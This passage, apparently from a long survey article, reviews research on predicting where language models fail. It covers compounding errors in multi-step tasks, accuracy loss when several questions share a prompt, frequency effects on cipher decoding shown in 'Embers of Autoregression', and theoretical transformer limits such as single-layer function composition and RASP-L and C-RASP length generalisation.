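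Accuracy fell to nearly zero on all three tasks as the graphs grew. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. The school method takes 9 single-digit multiplications for this and 25 for two five-digit numbers, and the number of additions grows at a roughly similar rate. If the error rate per step were the same in both cases, accuracy on five-digit numbers would be about 0.59^(25/9), or 23%. Measured accuracy on the largest problems was close to zero, so assuming a constant error rate per step was too optimistic.

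Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on problem sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger problems. The same happened when they trained it to write out the steps. They concluded that the model was matching parts of a problem to similar parts in its training data, and argued from theory that errors accumulate exponentially as problems grow.

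They also predicted which digits a model could get right without doing the full calculation. For this they used relative information gain, which measures how much knowing part of the input, X, reduces the uncertainty H about part of the output, Y:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

The result is 0 if X gives no information about Y and 1 if X determines Y completely. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn to end 7 × 49 with a 3 without working out the rest. The first digit of a product is closely related to the first digits of the two numbers. The models did learn these shortcuts. This forecast is more specific than pⁿ because it identifies the parts of an answer likely to be right even when the whole answer is wrong, and it requires only the definition of the task.

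Sinha, Arun and colleagues examined much longer tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026). They gave the models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the only difficulty was carrying out many simple steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, even for models that were almost perfect at the start, partly because models made more mistakes when the text in front of them contained their earlier ones. Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. If errors make further errors more likely, a forecaster can't measure p on the first few steps and assume it will stay the same.

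### Several solved questions in one prompt

In a chain of steps, an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong, so it is hard to tell whether those steps have become harder in themselves. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* by putting unrelated questions in the same prompt. They tested seven open models and Claude Opus 5 with 3, 6, 10 or 20 questions at a time. Each model was given only questions it had answered correctly in all three attempts when they were asked individually. The researchers then remeasured its accuracy on the individual questions in new runs, so that a few lucky answers during selection would not create a false drop in accuracy later.

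Claude Opus 5's accuracy on each question fell by about 7 percentage points when it answered ten at a time from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the questions had no effect on each other, accuracy on each would have stayed the same, and only the chance of getting all ten right would have fallen, according to pⁿ. A 7-point drop from 98% to 91%, for example, would reduce the chance of ten correct answers from 82% to 39%, assuming independent errors.

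The open models also lost accuracy, and the smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost the most. Nearly all responses were well within the length limit. The only two datasets without a general drop, one of simple facts and one of yes-or-no questions, require little reasoning.

In another experiment, Claude's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, from 89.5%, when it answered six questions at a time from all of GPQA-Diamond, including those it often got wrong. These prompts contained fewer questions, and accuracy on questions the model usually fails has little room to fall. The 7-point figure therefore applies to questions the model had reliably solved and would be a poor forecast for a typical mixture.

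### How reasoning shrinks

Li and colleagues think that the models fail because they reason less about each question. To measure this in the open models, they labelled the questions and told the models to name the label whenever they turned to a question. They could then count the tokens of reasoning spent on each one. If T(k) is the number of tokens a question gets when there are k questions in the prompt, the pattern was roughly

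T(k) / T(1) ≈ kᵐ

The median m across models and datasets was −0.54. At that value, each of ten questions asked together gets about 10^−0.54 = 0.29 of the reasoning it would get alone, so the model writes about 2.9 times as much reasoning in total as it would for one question.

The exponents vary widely around the median, from −0.88 to −0.04. With ten questions, these values would leave 13% and 91% of the reasoning, respectively. The newest of the open models, Qwen3.8 27B, had a median exponent of −0.15, which leaves 71%. Claude Opus 5's total output per question fell by only 18% with six questions, whereas an exponent of −0.54 would imply a fall of 62%. Anyone making forecasts for a new model would have to measure its exponent first.

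Questions that needed long reasoning lost about the same share of it as questions that needed short reasoning, but they lost more accuracy. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model writes 8,000 tokens about a hard question and needs at least 3,000, while it writes 2,000 about an easy question and needs only 400. With ten questions in the prompt, it writes about 2,300 tokens for the hard one and 580 for the easy one, so it fails the hard question but still solves the easy one.

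The difficulty of handling a longer prompt could also have caused the errors. To check, Li and colleagues gave the models single questions and cut off their reasoning at the length it had reached in the combined prompt. Accuracy fell again, and it again fell most on questions with long reasoning. The drop was generally larger than in the combined prompts, perhaps because models use their tokens better when they plan a short answer than when they are interrupted. These results support the researchers' explanation, although they don't know why models shorten their reasoning.

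Training affects how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning gets shorter. Three successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, shortened their reasoning at similar rates. The final version, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lost much less accuracy than the other two for the same reduction.

### Measured and predicted fragility

Li and colleagues call a question fragile if a model answers it correctly when it is asked alone but tends to fail it when it is combined with others in one prompt. For any one model, the same questions tended to be fragile however many questions the prompt contained. The drops in accuracy at different prompt sizes had a correlation of 0.81. Between different models the correlation was only 0.24, although it reached 0.56 for two Qwen3 models with the same kind of training. All three figures are corrected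 for measurement noise, so the raw correlations would be lower. A forecaster can therefore learn a lot by testing the same model on prompts of another size, but much less by testing a different model.

They used this to save computation. A model reasons less about each question when it answers questions in groups, so they put robust questions into large groups and put fragile ones into small groups or left them ungrouped. In one version, they measured fragility by running the model on each question in groups of several sizes. In the other, they predicted it from the question's text, which they converted into a list of numbers with a separate language model and fed to a simple linear predictor trained on other questions from the same dataset. The table shows the average reduction in tokens compared with answering every question separately.

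| Dataset | Tokens saved with measured fragility | Tokens saved with predicted fragility |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 33% | 9% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 52% | 6% |
| GSM8K | 51% | 20% |
| MATH-500 | 10% | 4% |
| Integrals | 15% | 38% |
| OneWordQA (simple facts) | 74% | 74% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 68% | 65% |

In both versions, average accuracy improved or stayed within about half a point of the original. The token savings are an indirect measure of how good the forecasts were, because the method keeps a question alone or in a small group unless there is good reason to think a larger group is safe. A weak predictor therefore mostly increases token use. On GPQA-Diamond, replacing measurements with predictions eliminated almost three quarters of the savings.

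Excluding the last two datasets in the table, the average saving was 32% with measurements and 16% with predictions. Including them raises the averages to 43% and 31%, but grouping questions at random did no harm on average on those two datasets, so there was hardly anything to predict. The predictor did better than the measurements only on integrals. Even the more fragile integrals lost very little accuracy, so measurements from a few runs were mostly noise, while the predictor could use the form of the integral.

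For Claude Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond, the measured version used 24% fewer tokens and lost 0.4 points of accuracy. The predicted version saved almost no tokens and lost 2 points, possibly because Li and colleagues had trained it on fewer runs to limit costs. Even for the open models, training the predictor took ten runs of each training question on its own and ten more at each group size. The predictor can then forecast results for new questions from the same dataset, but a new kind of task would require new measurements.

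## Forecasts from the next-word training objective

A forecaster can predict failures without new measurements by reasoning from how developers train models. Nearly all language models first learn to predict the next word (strictly, the next token) of text from the internet. Models later perform very different tasks, but this early training may still affect which ones they get wrong.

### The teleological approach

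*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) borrows a method from biology. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so a biologist would expect it to remember places better than the scrub jay, which depends less on stored seeds. Experiments have confirmed this. McCoy and colleagues call this reasoning from goals teleological, and they applied it to language models, which are trained to predict the next word (autoregression). They tested more models in a journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024).

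Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an output for a given input:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When the task is to decode a message, the first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as a piece of text. If the model knew the code perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second wouldn't matter. But a model's estimates are imperfect, so the first factor stays above zero for some wrong answers, and the second favors those that are more probable as text.

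One of the test messages used by McCoy and colleagues decodes to "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." Altering one letter of the code would turn "chanted" into "changed". Suppose a model estimates that the coded message fits "chanted" 50 times better than "changed", but that "changed" is 200 times more probable in this sentence. Overall, "changed" would then be four times as probable as "chanted". These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "changed". In tests of this kind, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. The researchers claim that models' errors should look as if the models calculated these two factors, but don't claim that models really calculate them.

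The argument leads to three predictions, which should hold even when the logic of the task stays the same:

- Models do better when the correct output is probable text.
- Models do better on common tasks, because more examples in training make the first factor more accurate.
- Models sometimes do better when the input is probable text, but this effect is weaker because neural networks usually cope well with new inputs to a familiar task.

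### A forecast for 25 ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". The same method decodes all 25 possible shifts. Someone forecasting from the task's difficulty would expect accuracy to be similar on all of them, or slightly better on small shifts, which need less counting.

A forecast from the training objective starts instead with how often each shift appears in text. McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large public collection of web pages, and found that three shifts were the most common: 13, which web forums use to hide spoilers; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 1, which is the simplest example. Anyone can therefore forecast, without running a model, that it will do well on these three shifts and badly on the other 22.

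GPT-4's results closely matched the forecast. McCoy and colleagues found that it decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got at least half right with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with any of the rare shifts. For example, it correctly decoded "Jryy, vg jnf abg rknpgyl cynaarq sebz gur ortvaavat" (a shift of 13) as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

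The forecast was less accurate about the order of the three common shifts. In C4, a shift of 13 is by far the most common, but GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, although its accuracy still had a peak at 13.

### Familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task

The same reasoning applies to other pairs of tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

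| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming acronyms | First letter of each word | 76 | Second letter of each word | 3 |
| Linear function | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0 |
| Encoding in Pig Latin | Usual ending, "-ay" | 39 | Invented ending, "-uv" | 13 |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse alphabetical order | 32 |
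| Sorting numbers | Ascending order | 82 | Descending order | 80 |

The two linear functions take the same steps to calculate, but the common one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. For an input of 328, GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4 for the common function but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 for the rare one. The gap in accuracy remained when McCoy and colleagues chose inputs so that both functions had the same answers. GPT-4 might have recalled some temperature conversions rather than calculated them, since web pages often give a temperature in both units. That would affect what the result shows about GPT-4's arithmetic, but the forecast was only about accuracy.

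Sorting numbers was a useful check because ascending and descending order are similarly common in C4, whereas alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order. If reversing an order were difficult in itself, GPT-4 should have had trouble with descending numbers too, but it did not.

However, a task's rarity poorly predicts how much accuracy will drop. GPT-4 still sorted 32% of word lists into the much rarer reverse order. A shift of 13 is only about 60 times as common as a shift of 2, yet GPT-4 could decode almost nothing with a shift of 2.

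McCoy and colleagues also chose tasks on which they expected models to make mistakes, because a model that gets everything right can't show an effect. The drops therefore don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose on everyday tasks. The researchers claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models can't do them.

### Probable and improbable answers

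"Embers of Autoregression" tested how the probability of the answer affects accuracy by making ordinary sentences from news articles less probable in two stages. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places was 51% when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a scrambled one. Its accuracy was 97% and 53% at putting a reversed list of words back in order, and 83% and 2% at swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it.

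McCoy and colleagues tested five models on five such tasks and found a significant effect in all but two cases. In one of those two cases, Gemini 1.0 got every answer wrong, so its accuracy could not fall any further.

We can also use the argument to predict what some wrong answers will look like. If a model can extract almost nothing from the input, its answer should depend mainly on what is probable as text. On ciphers with rare shifts, models often produced famous quotations. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be, that is the question".

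On most tasks, models did little better with probable inputs than with improbable ones, as predicted. The main exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, where a model can't work out the answer and must have seen it in training.

These results support the predictions, but they don't show that next-word prediction in particular is responsible. McCoy and colleagues note that any system that models text would probably favour probable sentences, and any system that learns from examples would probably do better on common tasks.

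Models trained in similar ways can also have different preferences. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave random strings of letters to three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families and asked which shift had produced them. No shift was a better answer than any other, but each model favoured some shifts, and the pattern differed between models. A forecast based on a single count of web pages would be the same for all three.

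### Tests on reasoning models

In the original experiments, models mostly had to answer immediately. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had models decode words one letter at a time. This helped a great deal, but GPT-4's accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was ("mariner" was a probable answer and "xcbrouw" an improbable one).

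The number of steps mattered too. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again from 20 to 25, apparently because GPT-4 could move letters forward instead of back, and a shift of 25 is only one step forward. A shift of 13 needs the most steps if letters can move in either direction, yet accuracy had a peak there. A forecaster would therefore need to consider both the number of steps and how common the shift is.

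OpenAI's o1 provided a stronger test because OpenAI had trained it to reason using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the approaches that solved problems in training. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version, o1-preview, and found that the effect of task rarity mostly disappeared. The model formed 100% of first-letter acronyms correctly and 99.9% of second-letter ones.

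With so few errors, though, there was little room for a difference. The gap returned when the tasks were harder, for example when o1 had to sort words that all began with "i". The model also used far more tokens on rare versions of two of the five tasks, even though its accuracy was nearly the same.

The o1 model was still less accurate when the correct answer was improbable. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may still favour probable text as it writes its reasoning, or that it may choose between several lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look.

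*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), a small study, supports the second explanation. In its tests, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, often treated its decoding of nonsense words as a possible mistake because the result wasn't English, then ran out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning flagged a similar possible mistake in the one nonsense message it had to decode, but its answer was correct. The model failed all five attempts to encode the same words.

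The study also tested GPT-4o, which lacks this kind of reasoning training. When decoding real words, it got 100% right with a shift of 3 and 68% with a shift of 9. For nonsense words, it got 28% and 32%, so the more common shift of 3 helped only when the answer was ordinary text. When asked for a program instead, GPT-4o wrote a correct one every time. A model that can run its own code should therefore avoid these errors.

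Other tests suggest that reasoning training reduced errors on ciphers without eliminating them. In *CipherBank* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 averaged 32% and 21% accuracy on two sets of encrypted messages, compared with 13% and 5% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) had models work out a general strategy before decoding. This helped most on uncommon shifts and also improved weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at low reasoning effort. These models are much older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current accuracy.

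The cipher results also show how well the approach predicts individual failures. Suppose a forecaster takes equal numbers of the most and least probable sentences and rates only the improbable ones as risky. The published accuracies imply an ROC AUC of 0.72 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for o1, so the forecast would rank o1's failures about as well as GPT-4's, although o1 made far fewer. Like the similar forecast for *MATH-Perturb*, it can't separate failures from successes within a group, and GPT-4 failed on about half of the probable sentences.

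### How next-word training can hide the difficult step

A model can fail on a task it has practised many thousands of times, and rarity can't explain such a failure. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) predicted one from a detail of the training method called teacher forcing. The model learns to predict each token of a correct answer while seeing the correct tokens before it, regardless of what it would have written itself.

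Their task is to find a path through a network of numbered points. Several separate paths lead out from the start, and only one reaches the goal. The model sees a list of connections in random order, such as:

9→18, 7→3, 25→9, 3→12, 7→25, 12→40

If the start is 7 and the goal is 18, the answer is 7, 25, 9, 18. This is easy to find by working backwards, because only 9 leads to 18, only 25 leads to 9, and only 7 leads to 25.

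In training, however, a model given "7, 25" can predict 9 by finding the connection that starts with 25, without using the goal. Only the choice between 3 and 25 requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later points on the path no longer help it learn to work backwards. It has to learn the whole procedure from whether it predicted the first step on the path correctly. Getting part of the procedure right doesn't help, because one wrong operation leads to an essentially random answer. If the procedure has l steps with C possible operations at each, the model may have to search through Cˡ combinations.

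If this argument is right, a model will choose its first step at random and then follow the path correctly, so it will succeed 1/d of the time, where d is the number of paths. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 examples and tested them on new ones of the same size and shape. The table gives the results, in percent, for GPT-2 Large, an older language model.

| Paths | Points per path, including the start | Random first step | Ordinary training | Whole path predicted at once | Path written backwards |
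|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, accuracy was close to 1/d. Models given a random first step nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal. The exception was the network with 20 paths, which models struggled to learn at all. Mamba, which is not a transformer, failed in the same way, so the transformer architecture was not the cause.

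To remove the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct answer in the model's input with meaningless placeholders. The model then had to predict several tokens ahead using only the list of connections, the start and the goal. GPT-2 Large learned three of the five networks in the table almost perfectly but failed completely on the other two. Smaller models usually failed. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method worked inconsistently. Its successes still support the explanation, since the same model could learn the task once the shortcut was gone.

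Other simple forecasts would have been wrong here. Someone forecasting from task frequency would have expected success, because the models had seen plenty of examples. Someone multiplying the accuracy of each step would have expected worse results on longer paths. But in the networks with two paths, accuracy was about the same whether the paths had 5 points or 20, because the error occurs at the first step instead of building up along the path.

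Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text causes similar failures. They suspect that such failures might affect stories with plot twists, where the writer has to plan the ending before writing the beginning.

### Reinforcement learning after next-word training

Reinforcement learning can help models learn a task that is hard to learn from next-word training alone. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The training data mixed short solutions with a few long ones that spelled out the reasoning. When long solutions were rare, next-word training needed extreme amounts of data or computation. Adding reinforcement learning allowed the models to solve new examples,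 partly because their responses became longer. A forecast based only on next-word training would therefore have been too pessimistic.

The first stage can still limit what the second achieves. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The failures were in the model's single most probable answer. When the researchers drew 64 varied answers per problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once, although a single attempt succeeded only 23.5% of the time. On these problems, reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Longer training did produce a modest improvement in reasoning.

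McCoy and colleagues concluded from their o1 results that a forecaster has to consider every kind of training a model has received. This is difficult for commercial models. OpenAI, for example, has not published exactly how it trained o1.

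## Forecasts from the transformer architecture

A forecaster can also start from a model's architecture, such as its number of layers and attention heads. If a transformer of a given size can't do a task at all, the forecaster should be able to work that out on paper. Theorists have tried this for questions that require two look-ups and for inputs longer than those in training.

### Two look-ups in one layer

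Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), then asks for the profession of John's mother. This task is an example of function composition. If g maps each person to their mother and f maps each person to their profession, the answer is f(g(John)).

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer can't reliably find a name in one list and use it to find an entry in a second list, if the lists are long enough. An attention head can bring the name from the first list to the question. But all the heads in a layer work at the same time, so no head can use that name to pick the right entry from the second list.

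The proof involves three imaginary people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace can send "Helen". Faye knows that the question is about John but not who his mother is, so her message has to cover every possible mother.

If there are n people and n possible professions, Faye could have any of nⁿ lists, and she needs n log₂ n bits to tell Xavier which one it is. With four people and four professions, there are 256 possible lists, so she needs 8 bits. If she can send only 7 bits, she has 128 different messages, so some lists must share a message. Two lists that share a message give different professions for at least one person. If that person is John's mother, Xavier can't tell which profession is right.

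A transformer layer faces the same limit because each attention head passes on only a weighted average of what it reads. Faye's whole list contributes d numbers to this average, where d is the size of the head's output, plus one number for the list's total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, that makes H(d + 1)p bits. The layer must therefore fail on some lists whenever

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

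If the layer is R bits short, its chance of error on random lists and questions is at least R / (3n log₂ n).

Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads that output 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, the limit is 32 × (128 + 1) × 16 = 66,048 bits. This is too few for lists with more than about 5,300 entries. With 10,000 entries, the layer would need 132,877 bits, and its error rate would be at least 17%. This lower bound never exceeds a third, however long the lists are.

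But the theorem covers only one layer, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Even for one layer, the two lists would take up more than 10,000 sentences, so the theorem doesn't predict failure on any ordinary question. Peng and colleagues also give short questions that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard got wrong, including one about the ages of three people. A list of three entries needs fewer than 5 bits, so this capacity limit can't explain those errors.

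### More layers and written steps

A second layer can use the name that the first layer found, so a deeper model can follow a longer chain. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, studied chains of L look-ups in which the prompt gives the lists in the reverse of the order needed. They proved that a small model with L + 1 layers can solve the task, but that a model with L layers can't if

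Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. Earlier results for several layers had relied on unproven conjectures.

The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but it applies only to enormous prompts. For two layers of the size used in Llama-3.1-8B, Hdp is 65,536, or 2¹⁶, and the exponent on the right is 1/256, so the prompt would need at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens for the theorem to apply. That number has more than 1,200 digits. Real models may fail on much shorter prompts, but this proof can't be used to predict where.

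Writing out the intermediate answers also helps. Chen and colleagues proved that even a one-layer model can solve the chain if it writes down each result. Peng and colleagues showed that a single layer needs more written steps as the lists grow, at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)) for long enough chains. This bound is also weak in practice. With the constant used in the proof, it guarantees only that a layer of Llama's size needs at least one written step when the list has 650 million entries. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a different attention mechanism that avoids the one-layer limit.

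A related theory has done better on commercial models. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) treats attention as a channel that can carry only so much information between parts of the input, and sorts tasks by how much information they need it to carry. Checking whether a route connects two points in a network, for example, needs a lot. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini succeeded on tasks that the theory rates as easy and failed on even fairly small versions of the hard ones. The paper also proves that a chain of thought can break any hard task into easy steps. A forecaster could therefore use the theory to decide which tasks need written reasoning, but not to predict which questions within a task a model will get wrong.

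### The RASP-L conjecture

The second kind of forecast concerns length generalisation, solving inputs longer than any in training. SCAN's length split tests this, and the networks Lake and Baroni trained did badly on it. Transformers generalise to longer inputs on some tasks but not others, and *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to predict which.

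A transformer uses the same weights for inputs of every length. If it has learned a procedure that doesn't depend on length, the procedure should also work on longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues described such procedures in RASP-L (the L stands for "learnable"), a version of the programming language RASP. Every RASP operation corresponds to something a transformer can compute, and programs can't contain loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L also excludes most arithmetic on positions. A RASP-L program can check whether one token comes before another or move one place along, but it can't find the middle of the input by halving its length.

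They conjectured that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can represent the correct rule for inputs of every length.
- The rule has a short RASP-L program.
- The training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works on them but fails on longer inputs.

They tested this by training small transformers from scratch on seven tasks.

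| Task | Short program? | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | 60 | Nearly perfect up to length 150 |
| Finding the most frequent letter | Yes | 10 | Typically 50% right at length 60 |
| Copying a string without repeated letters | Yes | 40 | Perfect at length 50 |
| Sorting numbers | Yes | 35 | Strong at length 50 |
| Copying a string made of two letters | None found | Various | Failed |
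| Adding numbers | None found | Various | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Parity (is the number of ones odd or even?) | None found | Various | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

The two copying tasks look alike, but a transformer can solve the easier one with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. When a model copying "a c d b" has just written "c", an induction head finds the "c" in the original and supplies "d". In "a b a a b", the letter "a" is sometimes followed by "b" and sometimes by "a", so the model has to keep track of its position in the string.

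Other researchers had already found parity and addition difficult for transformers, so those two results were a weak test. Predicting the effects of changing a task was harder. Zhou and colleagues worked out that parity would have a short program if the model labelled the positions of the ones and wrote down a running tally. With this format, every model trained on inputs of up to 40 bits was perfectly accurate at 50 bits. For finding the most frequent letter, they designed written steps that seem natural to people but need a more complicated program than the original task. Accuracy fell, as they predicted, contrary to the assumption that written reasoning always helps.

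Another experiment compared the conjecture with a rival theory. The task was to say whether all 20 bits of an input were ones, but the last five bits were ones in every training example. According to the rival theory, a model should learn the mathematically simplest function that fits the training examples, and that function ignores the last five bits. In RASP-L, however, the simpler program searches the whole input for a zero. The trained transformer got every test input right, including those with a zero among the last five bits.

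### C-RASP

RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so researchers can't prove that a task has no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more precise language called C-RASP. C-RASP programs count the positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract or compare the counts. They can use a token's position only in limited ways, such as looking at nearby tokens or every second token.

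The following program checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab". It calculates five values at each position i:

1. A(i) is the number of a's at position i − 1, which is 0 or 1.
2. P(i) is true if A(i) ≥ 1.
3. Q(i) is true if position i holds a "b" and P(i) is true.
4. C(i) is the number of positions up to i where Q is true.
5. L(i) is true if C(i) ≥ 1.

The value of L at the last position is the answer. For the string "baaba", the program gives:

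| | b | a | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Q | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The same five lines work for a string of any length, but no C-RASP program does the same for parity. C-RASP can count the ones, but it has no operation for checking whether a count is even, and Huang and colleagues proved that no combination of its other operations can check this.

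They also proved that no C-RASP program can check whether the last letter other than "e" is a "b", a task people would find trivial. The string "abee" passes and "baee" doesn't. No program can copy arbitrary strings or add long numbers either. The proof for copying and addition resembles the argument about Faye and Xavier. If a task has a C-RASP program, processing the second half of the input requires very little information about the first half, and that amount grows only with the logarithm of the length. Checking whether the two halves are identical requires far more, because every letter matters.

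For tasks that do have a program, Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner will eventually succeed. The learner sees the correct answers for every input up to a certain length and chooses the simplest transformer that fits them, by a particular measure of simplicity. Once that length is large enough, the chosen transformer is also right on inputs twice as long. The proof doesn't establish how large that length must be, or that models will fail on tasks without a program.

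Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to length 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, like the "ab" example), the models succeeded on all 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that don't. Results on eight other tasks, including copying and addition, also matched the theory. Most of the tasks came from earlier studies that had already reported where transformers struggle, so the theory was partly explaining known results. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) has since found the same pattern with training inputs of up to length 200 and test inputs of up to 500.

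### Tests on pretrained models

These experiments used small transformers trained on one task, whereas large language models are trained on a huge variety of text. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested whether the predictions still hold for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to copy strings, or find a given letter in a string and return the letter to its left or right. Veitsman and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model, on each task with inputs up to length 100 and tested it on lengths 101 to 200.

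| Prediction from C-RASP | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, given examples in the prompt | GPT-2 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right are equally hard | Right was always easier | Difference mostly disappeared |
| Models can extend retrieval from a letter's first occurrence to longer inputs | Poor even on short inputs | Perfect |
| They can't do this for its last occurrence | Poor even on short inputs | Accuracy dropped |
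| They can't do this for copying with repeated letters | Forward copying nearly perfect up to length 50 | Accuracy dropped |

The theory predicted all the fine-tuning results but was poor at predicting what the larger models could do when prompted. Veitsman and colleagues attribute the difference between left and right to the training text, which gives models more practice at continuing a sequence than at going backwards. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying but had little effect on backward copying, which relies on other heads. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened those heads.

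The large models copied short strings easily, so Veitsman and colleagues tried 500-token paragraphs (approximately) of scrambled Latin filler text. The models made occasional errors, which nearly always began at a token that appeared elsewhere in the paragraph with a different continuation. At these tokens, an induction head has more than one possible continuation to copy and nothing to determine which is correct. The more common such tokens are, the less this pattern helps with forecasting, because flagging most of the paragraph would catch most errors anyway.

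Frontier models still had this weakness in 2026. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings made of two symbols and turning lists of measurements into Python lists. The inputs were well within the models' length limits, but all three failed on many of them. On longer inputs, accuracy often fell well below 50%.

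To test the effect of repetition, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The fewer symbols they changed, the more repetitive the string was and the less accurately all three models copied it. Almost three years earlier, Zhou and colleagues had used their conjecture, which was based on much smaller models, to identify copying with repeated tokens as difficult.

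### What a transformer can express and what it learns

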